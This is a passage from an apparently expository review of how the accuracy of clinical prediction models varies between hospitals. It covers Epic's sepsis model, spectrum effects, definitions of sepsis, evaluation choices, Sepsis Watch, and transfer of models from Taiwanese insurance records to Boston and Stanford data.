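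Compared with Oregon, MetroHealth had a lower sepsis rate, which reduced the alert's positive predictive value, and a higher specificity, which raised it. After the exclusions, sepsis affected 6.4% of encounters at Oregon and 1.8% at MetroHealth. By the predictive-value formula, an alert with Oregon's specificity would be correct only 8% of the time at MetroHealth. The actual figure was 20%, because patients without sepsis were far less likely to trigger an alert at MetroHealth.

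Wong and colleagues also ran the first version silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version did better at every site. The improvement is smaller than the rise from 0.63 in 2021 suggests. The 2021 test covered hospital stays, whereas the 2026 test also included people who went home from the emergency department. On that broader group, even the first version exceeded Epic's original range at its best site.

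Every site in the study had tuned the model, yet large differences between hospitals remained. With no untuned site for comparison, the results do not show how much tuning helped.

### How easy patients raise the AUROC

The differences between sites look like a spectrum effect, in which the patients without sepsis probably matter most. A model can easily rank someone who comes to the emergency department with a sprained wrist below a patient with sepsis, because that person has a normal pulse, normal blood pressure and few blood tests. Other patients can look septic when they are not. A patient having chemotherapy may have a fever and an abnormal white blood cell count without an infection, and a transplant patient may have failing kidneys and take drugs that alter the usual signs of infection.

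A hypothetical example shows how this effect differs from that of prevalence. Suppose a model gives each patient one of three scores, and each type of patient gets the same mix of scores at every hospital.

| Score | Patients with sepsis | Brief emergency visits, no sepsis | Cancer, transplant and similar patients, no sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2% | 40% |
| Medium | 30% | 8% | 40% |
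| Low | 10% | 90% | 20% |

The model's AUROC is 0.92 for distinguishing septic patients from patients with brief emergency visits, and 0.61 for distinguishing them from the cancer and transplant group. A hospital's overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of patients it has in each comparison group.

| | Community hospital | Referral hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 20 | 80 |
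| Brief emergency visits | 900 | 300 |
| Cancer, transplant and similar patients | 80 | 620 |
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Alerts for a high score | 62 | 302 |
| Correct alerts | 12 | 48 |
| Positive predictive value | 19% | 16% |

Sepsis is four times as common at the referral hospital, yet a smaller share of its alerts are correct. If prevalence were the only difference, 51% of its alerts would be correct. Recalibrating the model would not help, because it would still rank patients in the same order.

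The community hospital's AUROC also depends on which patients its researchers include. Excluding the 900 brief visits would lower it from 0.90 to 0.61 without changing any patient's score.

Dutta and colleagues provide evidence of this kind from the Mass General Brigham network. They trained the second version of Epic's model on about 250,000 local encounters and tested it on 198,494 later ones. All the hospitals used the same model, record system and definition of sepsis, which rules out several other explanations.

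| Patients | Sepsis (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.9 | 0.89 |
| Emergency department only, not admitted | 0.3 | 0.92 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 10.0 | 0.75 |
| Admitted directly | 10.2 | 0.80 |
| Triage: less urgent | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Triage: urgent | 1.8 | 0.88 |
| Triage: emergent | 5.0 | 0.86 |
| Triage: immediate | 18.2 | 0.74 |
| Academic hospitals | 3.9 | 0.88 |
| Community hospitals | 2.3 | 0.90 |
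| Small rural (critical access) hospitals | 0.9 | 0.89 |

About two-thirds of all patients went home from the emergency department, while about three-quarters of those with sepsis were admitted. Most of the comparisons behind the overall AUROC of 0.89 were therefore between an admitted patient with sepsis and a patient well enough to go home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, in whom sepsis is harder to distinguish, the AUROC was 0.75.

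The model's accuracy also fell as care became more intensive. Dutta and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours and found an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They think sepsis is harder for the model to distinguish in intensive care because most patients there already have abnormal readings.

Ranking performance hardly differed among the three types of hospital, even though sepsis was four times as common at the academic hospitals as at the small rural ones. A hospital's overall sepsis rate is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model will rank its patients. A different rate can warn that the patients may differ, but confirming this requires comparing the types of patient directly.

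*Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) examines the problem in more detail within one institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables differed significantly between septic and other patients, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Common markers such as the white blood cell count did not distinguish the two groups in some departments. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, was the only marker linked to sepsis in all nine departments. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so the two percentages do not measure exactly how much information was lost.

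### The same effect in ordinary diagnostic tests

Doctors knew of this problem long before they had machine learning. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) trace its description to a 1978 paper and explain one way it arises. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar level. Measurement error mostly misclassifies people close to the cut-off, so a test's accuracy depends on how many of the people tested are close to it.

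One example is a test for bacterial infection. Its sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in a study that compares clearly infected patients from a hospital clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% and 92% in the general population. A family doctor whose patients have a 10% infection rate would expect 78% of positive results to be correct from the first pair of figures, but only 50% from the second pair of figures. The usual correction for prevalence does not reveal the difference.

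The pattern is common in published research. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a 2013 review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant relationship between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each additional point of prevalence. A 2023 analysis of 6,909 studies compared those with the highest and lowest prevalence for the same kind of test. In the quarter with the highest prevalence, the odds of detecting an ill patient were 47% higher than in the lowest, and the odds of correctly clearing a well patient were 53% lower. With that reduction in odds, a specificity of 90% would fall to about 81%.

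Where a disease is more common, patients also tend to be sicker, whether or not they have that disease, so these studies do not show that prevalence itself changes a test's accuracy.

The effect on sepsis alerts seems unusually large. Oregon's sepsis rate was 4.9 percentage points above MetroHealth's. If specificity fell with rising disease rates as much as it did in the 2013 review, Oregon's specificity should have been at most about 2.5 points lower than MetroHealth's, but it was 8 points lower. The comparison is rough because Wong and colleagues set a different threshold at each site to keep sensitivity at 60%.

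In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested an untuned copy of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three Boston-area hospitals, with alerts fixed at scores of 25 or more. Sepsis occurred in 0.7% of stays by patients under 34 and 7.0% of stays by patients over 69. Sensitivity was higher in the older group than in the younger (67% versus 35%) and specificity was lower (68% versus 99%), the same directions as in the diagnostic studies. The AUROC was also lower in the older group (0.75 versus 0.87).

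### Different definitions of sepsis

No single test can confirm sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying a rule to patient records. Dutta and colleagues compared three such rules. Sepsis-3, the usual choice in research, requires orders for a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and antibiotics, plus worsening organ function. SEP-1, which the US government uses to judge hospitals, requires at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse, and organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, a definition for public health statistics, requires a culture, sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

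| Definition | Sepsis (%) | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9 | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.11 |

For the same patients and scores, the sepsis rate more than doubled from one definition to another, and the AUROC varied by 0.09, almost as much as it varied between the four health systems in Wong's study.

The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels, and its AUPRC was highest for that definition. Relative to chance, however, SEP-1 was the easiest definition to predict, with an AUPRC about 13 times the prevalence, compared with 8 times for Sepsis-3. One likely reason is that SEP-1's signs of inflammation are vital signs and blood results, which the model receives as inputs.

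Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event also depend on what doctors do. A hospital that orders cultures and antibiotics more readily will record more sepsis, and a patient who isn't treated for infection will be counted as not having sepsis. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore cause the patient to be counted as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the second version went live. But all four sites had already been using alerts from the first version, so the check could not detect any effect of those earlier alerts.

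The start time matters too, since an alert is of little use once a doctor suspects sepsis. In Wong's study, counting only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered the AUROC slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC under Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the order for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used the first lactate order as the cutoff. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 with the lactate cutoff, which suggests this restriction also changed the mix of patients in the calculation.

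### Counting stays or counting predictions

Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays a week receives almost 700. Researchers can evaluate these scores by stay or by prediction. When evaluating by stay, they use one score per patient, usually the highest before sepsis began or the patient left. When evaluating by prediction, they check whether sepsis followed each score within a set number of hours.

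The choice can change the verdict on a model. Tuttle and colleagues analysed 31,951 stays, 3.3% of them with sepsis, in both ways.

| | By stay | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per correct alert | 6 | 24 |

They argue that scoring by stay makes the model look more accurate than it is. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, which left out false alerts earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, and a short stay leaves little time for a false alert.

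Length of stay could also distort comparisons between hospitals. The median patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. If each score independently had a 0.2% chance of causing a false alert, a patient without sepsis would have a 17% chance of at least one false alert over 93 scores and a 2% chance over 11. The real effect must be smaller, because a patient's consecutive scores are very similar.

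Wong's results suggest that this is not the main reason for the gap between the two sites. MetroHealth's AUROC was 0.10 higher than Michigan's when scored by stay, and 0.11 higher (0.86 compared with 0.75) when scored by prediction with a four-hour limit. The positive predictive value was much lower when scored by prediction, at 2% to 4% across the four sites, because sepsis rarely begins within any given four-hour period.

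Tuttle's figure of 0.62 is well below those AUROCs, and below the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found with an eight-hour limit. This may be partly because Tuttle and colleagues used the untuned model. They also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Their figure therefore leaves out any accuracy the model gained by giving higher scores in the first hours, when most sepsis begins, than later in the stay.

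Many hospitals mute further alerts for several hours after the first, to spare staff repeated interruptions. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC by prediction fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert first, which then mutes the correct one.

Changing only the time limit for counting sepsis cases can also change how useful an alert appears. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the first version in two public emergency departments in Houston. Of 7,183 patients with an alert, 7.6% developed sepsis within the next six hours, but 31.4% had it at some point in their stay. For half of the patients in that 31.4%, the alert came after sepsis had begun.

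The better way of counting depends on how the model is used. Counting by stay suits a hospital that uses the model to put patients on a watch list, because it makes roughly one decision per stay. The results by prediction are much closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Sepsis Watch is a neural network from Duke University in North Carolina. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, which seems at first to contradict the evidence from Epic's model.

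The model was trained on data from Duke patients seen in 2014 and 2015. The Ohio test used 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021, a period with several waves of COVID-19. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, gives the results for each site. Two of the departments belong to hospitals, and the other two are freestanding.

| Emergency department | Encounters | AUROC | AUPRC | Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity |
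|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City (hospital) | 121,131 | 0.919 | 0.252 | 23.9% |
| Barberton (hospital) | 48,244 | 0.906 | 0.248 | 23.1% |
| Green (standalone) | 22,893 | 0.960 | 0.177 | 16.3% |
| Wadsworth (standalone) | 12,737 | 0.928 | 0.216 | 20.1% |

The patient mix was favourable to Sepsis Watch. All patients entered through an emergency department, and Valan and colleagues used only the first 36 hours of each encounter, which excluded most of the sepsis that develops on wards. In similar settings, Epic's second version reached 0.90 at Emory, 0.92 at MetroHealth and 0.90 in the emergency departments of Mass General Brigham. Sepsis Watch's results are similar or slightly better, so most of its advantage over Epic's 0.82 at Michigan could be due to the patient mix.

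The definition of sepsis may also have helped. It combined two signs of inflammation with a blood culture order and evidence of organ damage, which makes it closer to SEP-1 than to Sepsis-3. At Mass General Brigham, switching from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1 raised the AUROC of Epic's model by 0.05.

The standalone department at Green had the highest AUROC but the lowest AUPRC and positive predictive value. One would expect this if the department saw more people with minor problems and fewer with sepsis.

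The Ohio results are harder to compare with Duke's own because Valan and colleagues give more than one set of Duke figures. They report an AUROC of 0.882 on Duke patients held back from training and 0.943 on later Duke patients, but elsewhere in the earlier version they give the original performance as an AUROC of 0.83 and an AUPRC of 0.257. Compared with those original figures, the combined Ohio AUROC was 0.09 higher, at 0.92, and the AUPRC was slightly lower, at 0.24. Moving a model to another state does not make it better at recognising sepsis, so a rise in AUROC of this size probably reflects easier patients or a different method of evaluation.

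The Ohio test is still good evidence that Sepsis Watch works in emergency departments other than Duke's, several years later and without retraining. The evidence does not extend to hospital wards. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Duke's 2020 account of the system's launch, lists as a limitation that the system had not been tested outside the emergency department. Valan and colleagues also had no access to Epic's model, so they could not run both models on the same patients. A useful next test would cover only the Summa patients admitted to the hospital. At Mass General Brigham, limiting the test to patients admitted from the emergency department lowered the AUROC of Epic's model by 0.14.

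## Taiwanese patient records and US hospitals

The sepsis models stayed within the United States. Moving a model between Taiwan and the United States changes the diseases, the length of hospital stays, the insurance system and the codes all at once, making it harder to tell why its performance changes. Few tests of American intensive-care models include Taiwanese patients. The main evidence comes from a mortality model trained on patients from both countries, and from models trained on Taiwanese insurance records and then moved to American hospitals.

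### Taiwanese intensive care

A single compulsory public insurer has covered nearly everyone in Taiwan since the late 1990s. Hospitals, clinics and pharmacies send it bills, known as claims, which make up the National Health Insurance Research Database. *Cardiogenic shock in Taiwan from 2003 to 2017 (CSiT-15 study)* reports that the database covers 99% of about 23 million people. The database links each patient's records across hospitals, while MIMIC-IV contains only care at one Boston hospital.

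Taiwanese claims from 2005 to 2007 held up to five diagnoses and five procedures per hospital stay, according to *Women receive more trials of noninvasive ventilation for acute respiratory failure*, whereas Boston coders could enter up to 39 diagnoses. A long-standing condition can therefore be missing from a Taiwanese claim because five other diagnoses filled the available spaces. The Taiwanese claims also list the tests that doctors ordered, but the published descriptions mention no laboratory results or vital signs.

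*ICU service in Taiwan* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) used the database to describe all 1,028,364 adults who entered intensive care between March 2004 and February 2009. The most common main diagnoses were ischaemic heart disease (12.5%), pneumonia (8.6%), stroke (7.7%), acute respiratory failure (6.1%) and septicaemia (5.1%). These percentages cover main diagnoses only, so they are not comparable with the Boston disease rates.

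About 20% of the Taiwanese patients died in intensive care, compared with 5% to 10% in the American and European databases. Part of the gap arises because Cheng and colleagues counted Taiwanese patients who asked to leave hospital at the end of life, so that they could die at home, as intensive-care deaths. The rate also varied within Taiwan, from 17.7% in large medical centres to 25.6% in small district hospitals.

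Two teaching hospitals can be compared more closely. Yeh, Kuo and colleagues (2024) combined MIMIC-IV with records from National Taiwan University Hospital in Taipei to train the pooled mortality model in *Early prediction of mortality upon intensive care unit admission*. The table describes the patients in the training data. SOFA scores organ failure from 0 to 24.

| | Boston | Taipei |
|---|---|---|
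| Admissions | 56,478 | 8,772 |
| Median age | 66 | 67 |
| Median weight (kg) | 77.8 | 62.4 |
| Diabetes (%) | 30.5 | 29.9 |
| Coronary artery disease (%) | 16.2 | 14.4 |
| Heart failure (%) | 28.5 | 5.5 |
| End-stage kidney disease, as labelled (%) | 22.3 | 6.7 |
| Metastatic cancer (%) | 6.2 | 10.0 |
| Admitted after an operation (%) | 13.3 | 49.9 |
| Admitted after an elective operation (%) | 6.2 | 37.2 |
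| Median SOFA score | 4 | 6 |
| Median days in intensive care | 2 | 3 |
| Median days in hospital | 6 | 16 |
| Died in intensive care (%) | 6.3 | 8.6 |
| Died in hospital (%) | 9.8 | 16.0 |

Taipei admitted many more patients after elective surgery than Boston did, and these patients usually do well, yet Taipei's death rate was higher. In eICU, 1.9% of patients with planned admissions died in intensive care. If elective surgical patients died at that rate in both cities, the death rate among other patients would be about 12.6% in Taipei and 6.6% in Boston. Taipei's emergency patients were therefore probably much sicker than Boston's. However, Taipei's figures also include dying patients who went home, and the two databases may define elective surgery differently.

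The heart failure figures are harder to believe. The two hospitals had almost equal rates of diabetes and coronary disease, so the fivefold difference in heart failure is probably due partly to how they recorded it. At another Taipei hospital, the heart failure rate was 10.6%.

In *Machine-learning models are superior to severity scoring systems*, Chou, Hsu and colleagues studied 12,377 patients from the medical and surgical units of the same hospital, Taipei Veterans General, between 2009 and 2018. Of these patients, 74.4% were on a ventilator at some point, 38.6% had cancer and 16.1% died in intensive care. At a hospital in Taichung, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Agitation-Sedation Levels in Intensive Care Unit Patients*, found that patients were on invasive ventilation in 76% of nurses' assessments. That figure overstates the share of patients who were ventilated, because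 nurses assess everyone every few hours and ventilated patients tend to stay longer, so they are assessed more times.

In eICU, only 21% of patients were on a ventilator. Figures in *Prediction of the mortality rate in the intensive care unit* imply a rate of about 45% among much sicker American patients, those with sepsis and low blood albumin, in both MIMIC-IV and eICU. That is still lower than the rate at Taipei Veterans. These Taiwanese units either admit sicker patients or use ventilators more readily, and the tables don't show which.

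### Diseases that are more common in Taiwan

Kidney failure is the best-documented difference. Patients with end-stage kidney disease need a transplant or dialysis, in which a machine or the lining of the abdomen filters the blood. In 2018, Taiwan had 3,587 treated patients per million people and the United States had 2,354, according to US national kidney registry figures cited in *Understanding the Burden of Kidney Failure in Trinidad and Tobago*. *Quality of life and cognitive assessment in healthy older Asian people* reports, from the same registry, that 3,429 of Taiwan's 3,587 were on dialysis.

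Chronic kidney disease is less common in Taiwan than in the United States, but kidney failure is more common. *Static and Dynamic Prediction of Chronic Renal Disease Progression* puts the prevalence of chronic kidney disease at 11.9% in Taiwan and 15% in the United States. Taiwan has more patients with kidney failure partly because they live longer. In 2018, it had 1.3 times as many new cases per million people as the United States (523 and 395), but 1.5 times as many patients in treatment per million. Nearly 60% of Taiwanese dialysis patients live for at least five years, compared with about 40% in the United States, according to *The association of socioeconomic status on kidney transplant access and outcomes*.

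In the two intensive-care units, the order is reversed, with 22.3% of the Boston patients and 6.7% of the Taipei patients labeled "end-stage". If the labels were correct, kidney failure would be 95 times as common among the Boston patients as in the American population, but only 19 times as common among the Taipei patients as in the Taiwanese population. The Boston label more likely includes milder chronic kidney disease, which affected 20.5% of patients at Taipei Veterans. If so, a model trained on data from both hospitals would receive an input whose meaning depends on the hospital.

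Hepatitis B, a viral infection that can cause cirrhosis and liver cancer, affects 15% to 20% of Taiwanese adults, according to *Hepatocellular carcinoma in hemodialysis patients*. It is far rarer in the United States. Taiwan began vaccinating newborns in 1984, and by 1999 the rate among children under 15 had fallen from 9.8% to 0.7%. Old records therefore come from a higher-risk population than the one now reaching middle age. Tuberculosis is also more common in Taiwan than in the United States.

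These differences in disease are well documented, but their effect on transferred models is mostly inferred. Taiwanese training data would include many patients with hepatitis B who later develop liver cancer, which should help a model learn the connection. The model might also learn to treat unexplained liver damage as a sign of hepatitis B, which would be wrong more often in Boston. None of the transfer studies described here tested either possibility, or compared results for patients with and without kidney failure.

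### One mortality model for two hospitals

Yeh and colleagues used 79,657 admissions, 11,076 (13.9%) of them from Taipei. They built one model that predicts death in intensive care from 18 items available on arrival, and another that uses 40 items from the first 24 hours. For testing, they held back later admissions, 12,103 from Boston and 2,304 from Taipei. Both hospitals supplied training data, so the test was not external validation.

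The best version of the arrival model had an AUROC of 0.856 (95% interval 0.845 to 0.867) on the combined test patients. Its AUPRC was 0.331, compared with 0.07 for guessing. The 24-hour model, which left out patients who died or left within a day, had an AUROC of 0.910 and an AUPRC of 0.473. The abstract gives the death rate in the 24-hour test as 17.4%, but that would require about 1,540 deaths, and only 1,012 patients in the entire test set died in intensive care. Subtracting the early deaths leaves a rate of about 8%.

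The article's main text gives no AUROC for either hospital alone. Separate results are in the supplement. Of these, the main text reports only that adding the Taipei patients to the training data improved the AUROC of the best type of model in Boston. It does not report whether adding the Boston patients helped in Taipei.

The combined AUROC gives little information about Taipei. For the arrival model, it is calculated by comparing each of the 1,012 patients who died with each of the 13,395 who survived, which makes about 13.6 million pairs.

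| Patient who died | Patient who survived | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 66.9% |
| Taipei | Boston | 17.4% |
| Boston | Taipei | 12.4% |
| Taipei | Taipei | 3.2% |

A doctor in Taipei needs to know which Taipei patients are at greatest risk, and only the last row measures that. If the AUROC for those pairs fell from 0.86 to 0.50 while the other values stayed the same, the combined AUROC would drop by about 0.01, no more than its margin of error. In practice, such a failure would affect the mixed pairs too, but a modest decline in Taipei could easily go unnoticed in the combined figure.

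A model can also do better on the mixed pairs by identifying the hospital. Taipei patients in the test died more often than Boston patients (9.1% and 6.6%), and they differed in weight, body temperature and type of admission, so a model can infer which hospital a patient was probably in. Giving every Taipei patient a higher score than every Boston patient would be enough for an AUROC of 0.525. This is slightly better than chance, but it would not help rank patients within either hospital.

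Averaging can also hide errors in the risk estimates. A model that predicted an average risk of 7.0% in both places would be right overall, but 0.4 percentage points too high in Boston and 2.1 points too low in Taipei, the smaller group. Yeh and colleagues describe the arrival model's calibration as good, but its Brier score was 0.085. Predicting 7% for everyone would score 0.065, which is better.

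Some inputs also differed in meaning between the hospitals. The Glasgow Coma Scale scores consciousness from 3 to 15, but staff cannot fully assess a sedated patient on a ventilator. In MIMIC-IV, such patients usually have a score of 15 if their nervous system is otherwise intact. The Taipei hospital followed a similar standard but used a local rule to adjust the scores of intubated coma patients. Yeh and colleagues warn that a sedated patient's score can fall anywhere on the scale, depending on who records it.

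A larger Taiwanese share of the pooled data may become possible. According to TrialX's *Taiwan Center of Outcome and Resource Evaluation*, the Taipei records come from one branch of a registry that is meant to cover many hospitals. The registry is modelled on an Australian and New Zealand database with more than 160 intensive-care units. Whether such pooling improves a model is a separate question from whether one score can describe the model.

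### Translating the codes

A model trained on claims learns from codes, so its training is of little use at a hospital that uses different ones. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, give the example of paracetamol, which may have one code in American data and hundreds of billing codes in Taiwan. Unless the codes are translated, a model has to learn each Taiwanese code separately, and none of that learning carries over to the American code.

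Sun and colleagues trained a model on the records of more than 3 million Taiwanese patients and 2 million Americans. They translated both sets of records into international or American standard codes, starting with official conversion tables. For the remaining codes, they used a large language model to propose matches and kept those it rated as medium or high confidence. They matched some of the rest by comparing their wording and left codes with no match unchanged.

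*Bridging the EHR Divide* (Zhang, 2026) instead translated American codes into the Taiwanese vocabulary. Direct conversion tables were enough for the MIMIC-IV records. The other American dataset, from Stanford, uses several coding systems with no complete conversion table. For codes without a direct match, a language model turned each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings had similar numbers. The program then picked the closest Taiwanese code and kept it if the similarity was above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1.

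A higher cut-off gives a larger share of one-to-one matches but leaves fewer codes in use. Stanford records diagnoses in SNOMED, a large international vocabulary of clinical terms. At a cut-off of 0.8, SNOMED terms matched 6,463 different Taiwanese codes, and 72% of those codes matched only one term. The other codes each matched several terms, which the model can no longer tell apart. At 0.9, 93% of the codes had a single match, but the number of codes in use fell to 3,329. Laboratory tests had the lowest share of single matches at the chosen cut-off, at only 32% of 497 codes.

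These percentages measure how often terms merge, not how often matches are correct. A one-to-one match can be wrong, and merging two American terms for the same disease may do no harm. The published analysis did not include a manual check of a sample of matches, so translation errors could account for some of the model's failures at Stanford.

### Learning from patients who share an outcome

Zhang pre-trained a transformer on the records of 3,989,369 Taiwanese patients from 1996 to 2013, which covered about 1.44 billion visits, and then fine-tuned it for American patients. Zhang repeated this process from scratch for each outcome, producing separate models for death, heart attack, lupus and others.

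The transformer turns up to five years of a patient's history into 256 numbers, scaled so that the similarity between two patients lies between −1 and 1. Pre-training adjusts the model so that patients who later have the outcome end up close together. For each group of 128 patients, the loss is

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/mᵢ) Σₚ log [exp(sᵢₚ / 0.07) / Σₐ exp(sᵢₐ / 0.07)]

Here i runs over the n patients who have the outcome and share the group with at least one other such patient. For each i, p runs over the mᵢ others with the outcome, and a runs over everyone else in the group. The similarity between two patients is s.

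Suppose a group contains two patients who later have a heart attack. Their similarity to each other is 0.9, and their similarity to each of the other 126 patients is 0.5. The fraction inside the logarithm is 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. If training lowers their similarity to the other patients to 0.3, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02. The model can therefore reduce its loss by bringing the two heart attack patients closer together or by moving the other patients away from them.

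The usual version of this method also pulls together the patients without the outcome. Zhang removed that part, reasoning that such patients may have little in common. One might have a broken hip and another pneumonia, and forcing their histories to look alike could discard useful information.

The method depends on how common the outcome is in Taiwan, because the model learns nothing from a group with fewer than two positive patients. If 1% of patients have the outcome, about 37% of random groups contain at least two positive patients. If 0.1% have it, fewer than 1% of groups do. A disease that is rare in the source country therefore contributes to very few training steps, even if the records cover millions of patients.

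Zhang tested the change by comparing several pre-training methods on about 400,000 of the Taiwanese patients. The table gives AUPRC. The first two outcomes come from MIMIC-IV, with all its training labels used. The last two come from Stanford, where the labelled data were 16 patients who developed the disease and 16 who did not.

| Pre-training | Readmission | Death | Heart attack | High blood lipids |
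|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.413 | 0.503 | 0.112 | 0.172 |
| Predict the outcome directly | 0.414 | 0.510 | 0.116 | 0.185 |
| Fill in hidden codes | 0.414 | 0.519 | 0.121 | 0.194 |
| Pull both groups together | 0.420 | 0.517 | 0.132 | 0.205 |
| Pull only positive patients together | 0.417 | 0.538 | 0.144 | 0.228 |

The new method was best for three of the four outcomes. The differences for readmission are within the variation between repeated runs. All the runs started from the same pre-trained models, so the reported variation excludes chance differences from pre-training.

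### Results in Boston

Zhang compared three versions of the model on MIMIC-IV: one pre-trained on Taiwanese patients, one pre-trained on Boston patients, and one with no pre-training. Zhang then trained all three on the same labelled Boston patients.

| Outcome | Measure | No pre-training | Taiwanese | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death (90 days) | AUPRC | 0.503 | 0.569 | 0.593 |
| | AUROC | 0.888 | 0.914 | 0.924 |
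| Stay of 7 days or more | AUPRC | 0.554 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| | AUROC | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.855 |
| Readmission (30 days) | AUPRC | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.421 |
| | AUROC | 0.625 | 0.633 | 0.637 |

Pre-training on Taiwanese records improved AUPRC 73% as much as local pre-training did for predicting death, and 65% as much for predicting long stays. However, the Taiwanese training group had 3.2 million people, while the Boston group probably had fewer than 180,000, judging by the size of MIMIC-IV.

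The mortality outcome is narrower than its name suggests, because it counts a patient as having died only if their next hospital stay began within 90 days of the first admission and ended in death. Someone who went home and died there counts as a survivor. This could matter more in Taiwan, where some dying patients choose to leave hospital, though the death label is based partly on discharge codes and may include some of them.

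These results also measure how well the model ranks patients rather than how accurately it estimates their risk. During fine-tuning, each positive patient had five times the weight of a negative one. By the odds formula for class weighting, this would turn a true risk of 10% into a prediction of about 36%. Zhang reports no calibration results.

### Does disease travel better than hospital practice?

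The second American test used *EHRSHOT*, a public benchmark from Stanford. Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) released the full coded histories of 6,739 patients, including those who never entered intensive care. They also released CLMBR, a model pre-trained on 2.57 million patients from the same institution. The benchmark measures how well a model performs with very few labelled examples, which is all that a small hospital, or any hospital studying a rare disease, has.

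Zhang compared the Taiwanese models with the best of four published rivals, usually CLMBR. The table gives AUPRCs alongside each outcome's prevalence.

| Outcome | Prevalence in test | 16 of each: best rival | 16 of each: Taiwanese | All labels: best rival | All labels: Taiwanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 6.8% | 0.118 | 0.153 | 0.184 | 0.191 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 2.5% | 0.123 | 0.151 | 0.472 | 0.305 |
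| Lupus | 0.9% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.179 | 0.093 |
| High blood lipids | 13.1% | 0.183 | 0.234 | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| High blood pressure | 12.7% | 0.224 | 0.266 | 0.258 | 0.295 |
| Long stay | 25.1% | 0.337 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.517 |
| Readmission | 11.9% | 0.297 | 0.243 | 0.412 | 0.343 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 4.2% | 0.181 | 0.090 | 0.324 | 0.138 |

With 16 examples of each kind, the Taiwanese models performed better than the other models on all five diseases. They performed worse on readmission and fell furthest behind on transfer to intensive care. Zhang suggests that the biology behind a disease is similar everywhere, while admissions and discharges depend on local practice and resources. This is plausible, but Zhang acknowledges that the experiments do not isolate the cause.

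Length of stay is the clearest problem for this explanation. Taipei patients typically stayed in hospital more than twice as long as Boston patients, so local practice must have a large influence. Yet Taiwanese pre-training improved predictions of long stays in Boston more than it improved predictions of death, and it beat the best alternative at Stanford when few labels were available. This is probably because sicker patients stay longer in both countries, and a difference in practice that affects all patients alike doesn't change how they rank by length of stay.

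The readmission results provide little evidence for or against transfer. Local pre-training barely improved readmission prediction in Boston, so there was hardly any gain for Taiwanese pre-training to match.

Relative to chance, the Taiwanese model predicted transfers to intensive care about as well as heart attacks. With 16 examples of each kind, its AUPRC was 2.2 times the prevalence for intensive care transfers and 2.3 times the prevalence for heart attacks. Its result for intensive care looked poor mainly because the rival model, CLMBR, reached 4.3 times the prevalence, possibly because CLMBR had learned from millions of Stanford patients how that hospital uses its intensive care unit. This supports the idea that local knowledge matters for intensive care admissions, but not the idea that the Taiwanese model had learned less about them than about heart attacks.

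CLMBR may also have had more useful inputs. Doctors often move a patient to intensive care after a worrying blood result, and Stanford's records include laboratory results, while the Taiwanese models learned from diagnosis, procedure and drug codes. The missing laboratory results could therefore explain much of the gap, even if doctors in both countries made decisions in the same way.

The disease results also have explanations other than biology. The Taiwanese models had already trained on Taiwanese patients with the disease they were to predict, whereas CLMBR had only trained to predict the next code in a patient's history. That advantage shrinks with more American labels, and with all the labels the Taiwanese models did worse than CLMBR on pancreatic cancer and lupus. The lupus test had only 20 positive labels, so it is weak evidence in either direction.

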